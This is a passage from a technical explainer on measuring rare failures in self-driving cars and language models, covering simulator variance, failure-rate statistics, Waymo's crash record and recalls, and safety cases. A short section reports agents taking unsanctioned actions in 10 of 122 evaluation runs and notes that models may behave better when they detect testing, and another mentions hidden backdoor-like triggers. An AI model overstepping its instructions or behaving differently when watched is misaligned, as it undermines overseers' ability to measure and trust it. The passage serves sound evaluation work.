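One cause is the physics engine, the part of the simulator that moves objects. It calculates their motion in small time steps. In each step, a very simple engine moves a braking car at its current speed, then reduces that speed. A car that brakes from 15 metres per second at 6 metres per second squared should stop in 18.75 metres. This engine stops it in 18.90 metres with steps of 20 milliseconds, and in 19.13 metres with steps of 50 milliseconds. Better engines make smaller errors, but the result can still depend on the step length. Many driving simulators use game engines,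 which can lengthen the steps when the processor falls behind, to keep the simulation running in real time, so another program on the same computer can change where the virtual car stops.

Timing between programs can also make simulated runs differ. The driving software often runs separately from the simulator, receiving virtual camera images and sending back commands. If the simulator doesn't wait for the reply, a plan that takes longer to compute reaches the virtual car later. Collisions can add further differences. When several objects touch at once, the processor may handle the contacts in a different order from one run to the next. This causes rounding differences like those in a busy language server, and each bounce can enlarge them. Simulated traffic may also use random numbers without a fixed seed.

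A tester can remove much of this variation by fixing the time step, fixing every seed, and running in *synchronous mode*, in which the simulator stops its clock until the driving software responds. But real traffic keeps moving while a car's computer finishes a slow calculation, so synchronous mode hides failures caused by late plans. One solution is to measure delays in a real car and add them to the simulation as fixed or seeded values. This makes the runs repeatable while still including the effects of late plans.

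### Measuring the simulator first

Before testing a driving system, the tester should find out how much the simulator varies without it. The tester can replace the driving software with a fixed list of steering and pedal commands, run the list 100 times, and compare the car's position at every time step. Any difference in position comes from the simulator. The tester then repeats the runs while other programs load the processor, and again with a collision in the scenario, to learn when the simulator stops being repeatable. The tester restores the driving software only after these checks.

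Suppose that the gap between the car and the van at the end of a scenario has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres with the fixed commands and 13 centimetres with the driving software. If the two sources are independent, their variances add, and the driving software contributes

$$\sqrt{13^2 - 5^2} = 12 \text{ centimetres}$$

This is only a rough guide, because the driving software reacts to its sensor input and may correct the simulator's small errors or enlarge them. If the fixed commands alone had produced 12 of the 13 centimetres, the test would be almost useless for assessing the driving software.

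Software engineers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without any change to the program. Suppose a car passes a simulated scenario on 90% of identical runs. A developer who runs it once before an update and once after has an 18% chance of getting two different results, even if the update changed nothing relevant. If 25 of 500 scenarios behave this way, four or five results will change by chance on average, and someone may spend days looking for a fault in the update.

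Developers usually rerun a failed test and accept a pass, which is dangerous here. If one rerun is allowed, a car that collides on one run in ten will fail the test only one time in a hundred. Inconsistent results may come from the simulator, which the developer should then repair. But if they come from the driving software, the developer should report the 10% failure rate as the test result. The runs with fixed commands help to distinguish between these two causes.

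Flakiness also distorts automated searches for dangerous scenarios. Such a search tries thousands of variations and keeps the one in which the car came closest to a collision, so it tends to pick scenarios in which the car happened to do worse than usual. A tester should run the worst candidates another 20 times or so before reporting them, and should also rerun some that narrowly passed, since a dangerous scenario can pass by luck.

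### Is the car varying, or the test?

On a track, a reference system with known behaviour serves the same purpose as the fixed commands. The tester can fit a car with an accurate positioning unit and a simple two-second warning rule, and drive it through the same scenario. The rule doesn't vary, so any variation in where the warning occurs must come from the approach, the dummy or the instruments. If the warning positions have a standard deviation of 0.6 metres for the reference system and 3 metres for the car's own system, these sources account for only about 4% of the car's variance.

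The Duke tests happened to include such a reference. The alert timers repeated to a tenth of a second, so the video method used to time events cannot have caused differences of many seconds. The lane-departure runs started less consistently. The driver aimed to nudge the steering wheel by a few degrees, but it turned by anything from 0.7 to 7.9 degrees. Bauchwitz and Cummings found no link between the size of the nudge and the car's response, but with only 28 runs they could have missed a moderate one. A steering robot would have removed this doubt.

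In the second study, an operator pulled the inflatable pedestrian across the road by hand while watching a clock. Pulling 10% too fast would put the pedestrian almost a metre further across by the time the car arrived, which might affect braking in a scenario designed as a near miss. Such timing errors would not easily explain why two cars braked on almost every run while B3 braked on little more than half, unless the operator pulled differently for B3.

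When two runs end differently, a developer with access to the car's recordings can replay each one repeatedly on the bench, as described earlier. If each recording always reproduces its original result, the difference was in what the sensors received. If one recording produces both results, the cause is in the software or its timing.

An outside tester without that access can still learn a lot by changing the scenario in small steps. The tester can start the pedestrian dummy slightly earlier or later in each group of runs, instead of running one near miss 20 times, and plot how often the car brakes. A consistent car will go from almost never braking to almost always braking within a narrow range, about as wide as the error in the dummy's position. A car that varies by itself will brake on some runs and not on others over a much wider range. If two cars switch sharply but at different points,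 each repeats itself well, and the tester should look for a difference between them, such as the aim of a camera.

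## Estimating how often rare failures happen

A car that brakes for a dummy pedestrian on all ten test runs may still fail to brake on one approach in a thousand. Even a hundred runs would probably not reveal this, but a fleet that meets 5,000 pedestrians a day would fail to brake for about five of them. Language services answer millions of requests, so they have the same problem on a larger scale. Testers need to know which failure rates they can rule out when a system passes every test, and how to estimate rates that are too low to observe directly.

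### What a clean record rules out

If a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have a chance of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*. It works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The limit is the highest failure rate that is plausible given a record with no failures, and the true rate may be far lower.

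Five track runs without a failure give an upper limit of 45% on the failure rate. (The rule of three would give 60%, so small tests need the exact formula.) Ten clean runs lower the limit to 26%, and twenty lower it to 14%. Showing that a car fails on fewer than one approach in a hundred requires about 300 clean runs, which would take weeks on a test track.

Prompts cost less than track runs, but a tester needs about 30,000 of them without a failure to show that a language model gives a forbidden answer to fewer than 1 prompt in 10,000. If one prompt fails, the tester would have needed about 47,000 prompts, with no other failures, to make the same claim. The tester should set the number of prompts in advance, because anyone who keeps testing until the results look good will sometimes pass a bad system by luck.

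Deaths on the road are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. At NHTSA's estimated rate for 2024, about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance falls to 250 million miles.

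Fleets are now larger than the hundred cars Kalra and Paddock assumed. Waymo (2026) reports more than 4 million driverless miles a week, enough to cover 275 million in about 16 months. But 275 million miles without a death would only show that the fleet was no deadlier than human drivers. Showing that its death rate was a tenth of the human rate would take ten times the distance, or about 13 years at Waymo's present pace. Kalra and Paddock also asked what a company could prove before it sold rides, whereas Waymo drove most of its miles after it began selling them.

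### When failures do occur

Once a fleet has had some failures, the tester can estimate a rate and put an interval round it. If failures happen independently and at a steady rate, with an average of $\mu$ over the distance driven, the chance of exactly $k$ failures follows the *Poisson distribution*:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

The lower limit of the exact 95% interval is the value of $\mu$ at which there is a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the observed one. The upper limit is the value at which there is a 2.5% chance of a count at least as low.

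| Failures observed | 95% interval for the average | Interval divided by the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | – |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 0.2 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

Dividing these averages by the number of miles or trials gives rates. The upper limit for zero failures is 3.7 here rather than 3 because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at the upper end.

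The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures the tester has counted, however far the cars have driven. Estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes $(1.96/0.2)^2$, or about 96 failures. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to produce that many. Waymo would need about 42 years to drive that far at its present pace. Safer systems are harder to measure, because a fleet with half the death rate would take twice as long to produce the same number of deaths.

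Researchers get round this by counting more frequent events, such as injuries and crashes that set off an airbag. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of about 77 police-reported injuries per 100 million miles, so roughly 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches human drivers on that measure. Using injuries this way assumes that a fleet with fewer injuries also has fewer deaths. That is likely if the fleet has fewer crashes of every kind, but it could be wrong if the software prevented thousands of minor collisions and introduced a new, deadly kind.

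### The older argument from aircraft software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before carmakers did. Civil aviation commonly sets a target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testing for that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 34 years on ten thousand. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that this much testing is infeasible. They also rejected two possible shortcuts. One extrapolates from the falling rate at which engineers find faults during debugging. The other runs several separately written versions of a program and takes a vote. They rejected the second because its very low predicted failure rates depend on the versions failing independently, which nobody can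 verify without the same infeasible amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. They asked what an observer should expect next from a system that has never failed. If the observer starts with no preference among possible failure rates and sees no failure for a time $t$, the chance that the system also survives a further time $s$ is

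$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To be 99% confident that it will drive the next million miles without failing, an observer would need a record of 99 million failure-free miles. Anyone who claims more confidence from the same record must be relying on something else, such as an analysis of the design.

Developers usually have some reason for confidence besides the miles driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* is a message to a system safety mailing list from a researcher at City, University of London, who worked on a later reanalysis of Kalra and Paddock's problem. He points out that nobody would build a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives, so the useful calculation is how much the miles add to that confidence. He writes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that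 the result depends heavily on the initial confidence.

What engineers conclude from test miles depends on what they believed beforehand. For example, two engineers might each think that a car is either good, with a tenth of the human death rate, or bad, with twice the human rate. The car then drives 100 million miles without a death. The chance of this is 90% if the car is good and 11% if it is bad. An engineer who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the car was bad should now put that chance at 1.4%. One who started at 50% should now put it at 11%. Both have calculated correctly from the same miles, but they may still disagree about whether to release the car.

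The argument is weaker for cars than for aircraft. Shladover's figure of one fatal crash per 3.6 million hours of human driving is about 280 times the failure rate aviation allows, so a large fleet can gather relevant evidence in years instead of millennia. The argument remains strong before release, when the fleet is small, and for any claim that self-driving cars are far safer than human drivers.

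### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published more evidence than any other driverless fleet. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The counts below are calculated from its published crash rates and their differences from a human benchmark. The intervals are Poisson intervals, calculated as if the benchmark were exact.

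| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The 95% reduction is based on only three crashes, but its interval is far from zero because so few crashes would be very unlikely by chance when 58 were expected. The upper limit of 8.8 crashes would match the expected number only if the benchmark overstated the risk of human driving more than sixfold.

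Waymo takes the data on its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and it counts crashes regardless of fault. It classes an injury as serious if the police report does. When it cannot get a police report in time, it marks the case as unknown, so the count of three serious cases could rise. Three more would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

The human benchmark takes more work to build:

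1. Waymo's researchers take police-reported crashes and total mileage for the counties where it operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. An average crash in police data involves 1.8 vehicles, and the mileage total includes the miles of all of them. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.
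3. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Dense districts have higher crash rates than quiet ones.
4. They raise the benchmark for reported injuries because, by NHTSA's estimate, the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. They don't adjust the other two benchmarks, although human drivers probably leave some of those crashes unreported too.

The fourth step matters less than one might fear. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%.

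The reported reduction in crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix, even though its cars had slightly more such crashes per mile in San Francisco. The reduction is larger there because the human benchmark is more than three times as high. Percentages are also unreliable when few crashes are expected. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

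The reduction also varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. In front-to-rear collisions, it had 88, compared with a predicted 169. These include crashes where another car hits a Waymo from behind. Waymo's software can do less to prevent those, although how a car brakes affects whether the one behind can stop.

### What critics dispute

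Critics have long said that Waymo chooses its roads. Analysts cited by Quartz note that the cars drive only on urban streets that the company has mapped in advance. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in a study of earlier data happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo replies that it weights the benchmark by area. This adjusts for easy districts, but not necessarily for easy streets within a district, or for the time of day, for which the mileage data are too coarse. Easier driving conditions could plausibly explain part of the gap, but hardly a factor of five in injury crashes. The comparison leaves out freeways and snow, so no weighting can provide evidence about them.

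Another complaint is that the total pools many versions of the software. Waymo answers that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. Its successive data updates allow a partial check. Through March 2026, Waymo had about 3 serious-injury crashes where it expected 50. Three months later, it still had about 3, where it expected 58. The newest 50 million miles therefore contained no such crash, against about eight expected, and the rule of three puts the rate at least 60% below the benchmark. The same miles had about 28 injury crashes, against 162 expected. These figures are approximate because of rounding, and revisions to the data could have shifted them, but they give no sign that Waymo's total looks good only because of older versions. Even three months can span several software releases, and the next section discusses which evidence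 still applies after an update.

Waymo also analyses its own safety. It publishes the data behind its figures, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed journals. The best independent check so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the institute compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and years. It found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police.

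The second number depends on judgement. Companies have to report every scrape, so the IIHS researchers read 736 reports on automated vehicles and judged that only 22% described crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Jacobs gives the resulting rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. If a looser standard had doubled Waymo's count, its rate would have been 37% lower than the human one. The reduction also varied by city, with 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one.

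Even this study relied on mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warns that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

The result also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo replies that its cars replace the driving that actually happens. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than for recent models. That largely answers the objection about old cars, but not the one about drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody records the mileage of sober, attentive drivers separately. Someone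 choosing between a robotaxi and a careful driver therefore can't rely on the 95% figure.

The evidence is weakest for deaths. Waymo counts them with serious injuries and does not yet publish a separate comparison, because it has too few miles for a significant result. At the national rate of 1.09, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so one or two deaths in a fleet would not have shown whether it was safer than human drivers. Waymo instead cites a study in which it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is reasonable evidence that the software avoids common human errors, but the study included only human crashes, so it cannot reveal errors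 the software might make that human drivers rarely do.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in the Infobae article that aggregate dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. The events of 2026 are a good example.

### Why copies fail together

On 11 April 2026, a driverless Waymo passed ramp-closure signs and entered a planned construction zone on a Phoenix freeway. The same thing happened five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, but on 18 May seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall covered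 all 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel, and Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect.

Human drivers make most of their mistakes independently, but copies of the same software tend to respond alike to the same kind of scene, so one fault can produce many failures when that scene appears. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The thirteen events that Waymo dates are clearly not independent. Even if its cars had used freeways on only ten days in that period, independent events at the same average rate would produce seven or more in a day only about once every 2,500 days.

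This makes the intervals described earlier unreliable. Thirteen independent failures would place the true average between about 0.5 and 1.7 times the estimate. If the thirteen events amount to three separate occasions, the range is closer to 0.2 to 2.9 times. Miles are also the wrong unit for such a fault, because a million failure-free miles on freeways without roadworks don't test for it. The tester needs to know how many closures the cars met and how many they handled correctly, but the recall report gives only the failures.

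Language tests have the same weakness when many prompts resemble one another. If prompts come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ prompts are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 30,000 prompts that a tester has made from 300 templates, with 100 variants of each and a correlation of 0.5. They are worth about 600 independent prompts. If all 30,000 are clean, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 200, not the 1 in 10,000 that the tester wanted to show.

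Common causes also limit what a fleet's average failure rate can show, because the same rate can come from cars failing separately or all at once. If each of 4,000 cars independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping dead on a given day, about four will stop each day, and a city can cope with that. If a shared fault stops all 4,000 on one day in a thousand, the average is the same, but the stopped cars may block an ambulance.

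Backup systems have a similar problem, because their failures can share a cause. Two independent obstacle detectors that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 will both miss about one in a million. Two copies of the same detector that receive the same input will both miss one in 1,000. If a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, the pair will miss about one in 10,000, a hundred times the rate for independent detectors. Writing the software separately does not guarantee independence. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program written by different programmers and found that several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Learned systems may do no better if they are trained on similar data. Similarly, a second copy of a language model may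 miss the first copy's errors when asked to check its work.

When copies of a system share a fault, developers can apply one repair to all of them. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June. No campaign could retrain 3,871 human drivers in two weeks. But the whole fleet then depends on the repair working well enough.

In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November and noted that the incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo then stopped using freeways elsewhere too. On 19 November it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. The recall covers 4,488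 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall, and that it reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

An earlier repair raises the same doubt. Waymo recalled over 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they sometimes slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove past them. NHTSA opened a query into that repair in November 2026, and The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had updated every car. The company says it has since made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The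 lack of citations is more reassuring if its cars have met many stopped school buses in those months.

Waymo's low injury rate on city streets is consistent with a dangerous construction-zone fault in every freeway-capable car. The company's comparison excludes freeways, and a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone adds nothing to a count of injuries. But if workers had been in the cars' path, a single night could have added several serious crashes to a total of three.

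### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

Anyone with access to a language model's word probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular output without waiting for it to appear, which isn't possible for a car on a road. If a harmful reply has 12 tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 0.3 in turn, the chance of the whole reply is $0.3^{12}$, or about 1 in 1.9 million. Calculating this takes one pass through the model, while estimating it by sampling would take millions of runs. But the calculation covers only one exact wording, and a model can express the same harmful advice in many ways, so the result is a lower limit on the chance of the behaviour.

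Users also send far more prompts than testers can try, and most of the risk may come from a few unusual ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts. The extrapolation relies on a roughly straight-line relation, among these prompts, between −log(−log p), where p is the probability of the behaviour, and the logarithm of the prompt's rarity.

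As a hypothetical example, the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts might each have a chance of at least $10^{-8}$ of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 a chance of at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves when the prompts are ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, 1 prompt in 10,000 has a chance of at least $10^{-2}$, and 1 in 100,000 a chance of at least $10^{-1}$, or 10%. A tester with a few thousand prompts, none of which has produced the behaviour, can then predict that it will occur regularly in a service with a million users. Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they tested, for behaviours that included help with dangerous chemistry.

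Such a forecast assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts and that the line stays straight beyond the data. The first assumption fails when an attacker deliberately searches for prompts that cause failures. The second would fail if there were a rare trigger of a completely different kind, such as a particular password, because the ordinary prompts would give no sign of it.

*Importance sampling* makes rare failures common on purpose and then corrects for it. Imagine that 1 in 10,000 users' prompts contains a certain confusing phrase, and that the model fails on 5% of those. The overall failure rate is 5 in a million, and a tester who samples ordinary prompts would need about 600,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. A tester who suspects the phrase can put it in half of 2,000 prompts and will see about 50 failures. Since the phrase is 5,000 times as common in the test as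 in use, each failure counts for only 1/5,000:

$$\frac{50}{2{,}000} \times \frac{1}{5{,}000} = 0.000005$$

That gives the right answer with 300 times fewer prompts. But the other 1,000 prompts don't contain the phrase, and even if none of them fails, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 0.3% on ordinary prompts, 600 times the rate the tester measured. Importance sampling gives a precise estimate of the danger the tester thought of, but only a loose upper limit on the rate of other failures. The same applies to cars in simulation, where testers can make pedestrians step out suddenly a thousand times more often than on real streets.

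Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that depend less on guessing the trigger. They used small models of one to four layers and outputs whose true probabilities, found by brute force, ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Some of their methods used importance sampling with an automatic search for inputs that made the output more likely. Others, which didn't need to find such inputs, fitted a simple probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and calculated how often those numbers would reach values that produce the output.

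Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. The second approach is still more interesting for safety, because importance sampling relies on a search that can fail to find a well-hidden trigger. But the second approach assumes that the model's internal numbers follow the fitted distribution even in its extreme regions, and a hidden trigger might be where they don't. Results on a four-layer model don't show that either approach works on a commercial one.

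Failure rates are even harder to estimate for language agents. An agent's harmful action may follow dozens of steps, each of which depends on what a website or database returned, so a single pass through the model can't give the action's probability. Testers mostly have to run the agent repeatedly and count how often the action occurs.

### Ten runs in 122

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, a rate of 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval is about 4% to 14%. Such actions are therefore not extremely rare under the test conditions, but their true rate is uncertain by more than a factor of three.

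The interval does not apply to ordinary use, because the runs are not a random sample of it. Evaluators choose tasks in which an agent has the opportunity to overstep its instructions, and they may give it more access, or fewer safeguards, than a customer would. Most ordinary tasks offer no such opportunity. If 1 customer task in 1,000 resembled the test and the others carried no risk, a rate of 8.2% in the test would mean about 1 unsanctioned action in 12,000 tasks. If 1 in 10 resembled it, the rate would be about 1 in 120. The 122 runs contain no information about how often customer tasks resemble the test, so the tester would have to study what customers ask the agent to do.

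Tests can also underestimate the failure rate. A model may detect that it is being evaluated and behave better than usual, and customers may run an agent for longer than any test did. The interval would also be wider if the tests were repeated runs of a few scenarios.

Results like this are more useful for comparing versions of a system under identical conditions, although 122 runs are few even for that. Even if a new version took unsanctioned actions in only 3 of 122 runs, down from 10, the difference could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally prone to such actions, a difference at least this large in the new version's favour would still occur about 4% of the time.

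## Deciding whether a system that varies is safe to release

When a company wants to release a learned system, it usually has a good test record, an uncertain estimate of the failure rate and a list of faults it has repaired. Someone has to decide whether that is enough evidence to release the system. Aviation and nuclear regulators examine how a system works inside and require it to respond the same way every time it meets the same conditions. Human drivers, by contrast, get a licence after a short test, and police and insurers count their crashes afterwards.

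### Inspecting the design or counting the harm

DO-178C, the main guideline for software in civil aircraft, requires developers to trace their code back to written requirements. For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a braking rule needs both a short time to collision and a valid radar signal, one pair of tests changes only the time and another changes only the signal. An engineer can then reason about untested inputs, because the same few rules handle them. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues, notes that nuclear reactor protection systems must respond identically whenever conditions call for a shutdown. It explains that a system with known, expected failures is often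 preferable to one that fails rarely but unpredictably.

Determinism alone provides much less than this. A neural network with fixed parameters can run deterministically, but no single parameter corresponds to a written requirement. Testing all the code doesn't help either, because a network runs nearly all of its code on every image. A test on one camera frame could therefore cover almost all the code and reveal nothing about how the network will handle the next frame.

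The best argument for counting harm is that people on the road care about whether they get hit, not whether an engineer can read the software. A regulator that insisted on inspectable code would keep out cars like Waymo's, which have a far lower injury rate on city streets than human drivers. Delay also leads to more deaths. In nearly all the futures that Kalra and Groves of RAND modelled in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), releasing automated cars when they were slightly safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they were almost perfect. But the regulator has to know that the cars are slightly safer, and it can't learn that from a small fleet before release.

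Total harm can also fall while harm to one group rises. For example, automated cars could reduce a city's road deaths from 100 to 60 a year while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30. Koopman and Widen argue that, to be acceptably safe, automated cars must not only reduce net harm but also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups and avoid driving negligently.

### After something goes wrong

The two approaches differ most after a failure. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Rule-based software had repeatedly pushed their noses down because a faulty sensor on each plane reported too steep an angle. Being inspectable did not make the software safe, but investigators could explain exactly what it did. Boeing then changed the software to compare two sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could push the nose down.

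Waymo could not explain its construction-zone failures precisely, and its cars entered closed lanes again after the first repair. A developer can retrain a network and test it on thousands of closures, which may show that the failure has become rarer, but there is no changed line of code to prove that it can't happen again. A refresher course can't prove that a human driver won't repeat a mistake either, but that driver controls only one car at a time, while a fault in the network can affect every car that uses it.

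Statistics can also put a limit on how often a system fails more easily than on how much harm a single failure can do. If a refund agent has made ten mistakes of about $20 each, the next one could still be $50,000. A separate program that rejects any refund above $100 prevents this. Engineers can sensibly write rules for the harms they can define in advance and use statistical evidence for everything else. This works less well on a road, where many dangers, such as a worker about to step backwards, are hard to define in a rule.

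### Whether a driving system should have readable parts

Developers of self-driving cars disagree about how much of the system people should be able to inspect. In a modular design, one component finds objects, another predicts how they will move and a third plans a path. Each passes on a description that an engineer can check. In an end-to-end design, developers train the whole system together, from sensor data to path.

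Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA argued for the second design in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Their network learned from about 72 hours of driving to turn a camera image directly into a steering command. They reasoned that training the whole system improves the driving itself, while training a separate lane detector improves only an intermediate step that engineers chose. They reported that the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical local drive. They counted each human intervention as six seconds of human driving, so 98% meant about 12 interventions an hour.

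A readable description also loses information. "Pedestrian, standing, one metre from the kerb" leaves out that she is looking at her phone and leaning forward. An end-to-end network can learn to use such details without anyone naming them.

Researchers at Waymo and at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, found evidence for keeping separate parts. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Waymo's Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a planner to imitate human driving. Even with a separate perception system and a separate controller, 30 million examples were not enough for the planner to handle complex situations. The researchers had to add artificial examples of the car out of position, and training penalties for collisions and leaving the road. Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) proved that end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than modular training in some cases. They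 did not show that ordinary driving is one of those cases, and both papers predate today's much larger models and data sets.

The designs have since become more alike. Waymo's current system passes both readable objects and internal numbers between its parts. With a mixed design like this, the tester needs to find out whether the planner uses the readable objects. A screen might show the van while the planner relies on internal numbers that don't include it. A simple test is to delete the van from the object list and check whether the plan changes.

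Modular systems are easier to test in parts, but parts that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. For example, a detector might be allowed to misplace a cyclist by half a metre, and a planner might leave exactly half a metre of room. The car can then touch the cyclist even though both parts meet their requirements. A readable description that an independent program can check matters more for a release decision than whether the developer trained the network in one piece.

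### How a safety case combines evidence

A safety case states what the developer claims, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects them. For example, a robotaxi company might claim that its car enters no more than 1 in 1,000 of the closed freeway lanes it meets. It has this invented evidence:

| Source | Closures | Entries | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 10,000 | 4 | A rate of about 0.04% in the simulator |
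| Track tests | 60 | 0 | A rate below about 5% |
| Road tests with a safety driver | 400 | 0 | A rate below about 0.75% |

The physical tests can't support the claim by themselves, since that would take about 3,000 closures without an entry. The company is therefore relying on its simulator, so the safety case has to show that the simulator predicts what happens in the real world.

The tester can remove cones and rotate signs until the simulated car fails about half the time, then build the same layouts on a track. Easier scenarios would reveal little, because the car would pass almost all of them both in simulation and on the track. If the real car fails in 18 of 20 runs, the simulator underestimates how often the car fails. If it fails in about ten, the simulator has passed a test it could have failed, though this does not prove that the figure of 0.04% is right.

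After release, the company can keep checking its safety claim by monitoring the fleet. If the fleet meets 200 closures a week, the claimed maximum rate allows one entry every five weeks on average. At that rate, the chance of two or more entries in a given week is less than 2%. The company can decide beforehand that two entries in a week will stop all freeway driving, which is easier than debating it afterwards, when stopping will cost money.

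A safety case can become a formality when the people preparing it already assume the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A self-driving company with millions of miles driven safely could easily make the same mistake. The developer can guard against this by writing down which result would disprove each claim in its safety case and having someone with no stake in the launch look for that result.

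### What the four standards add

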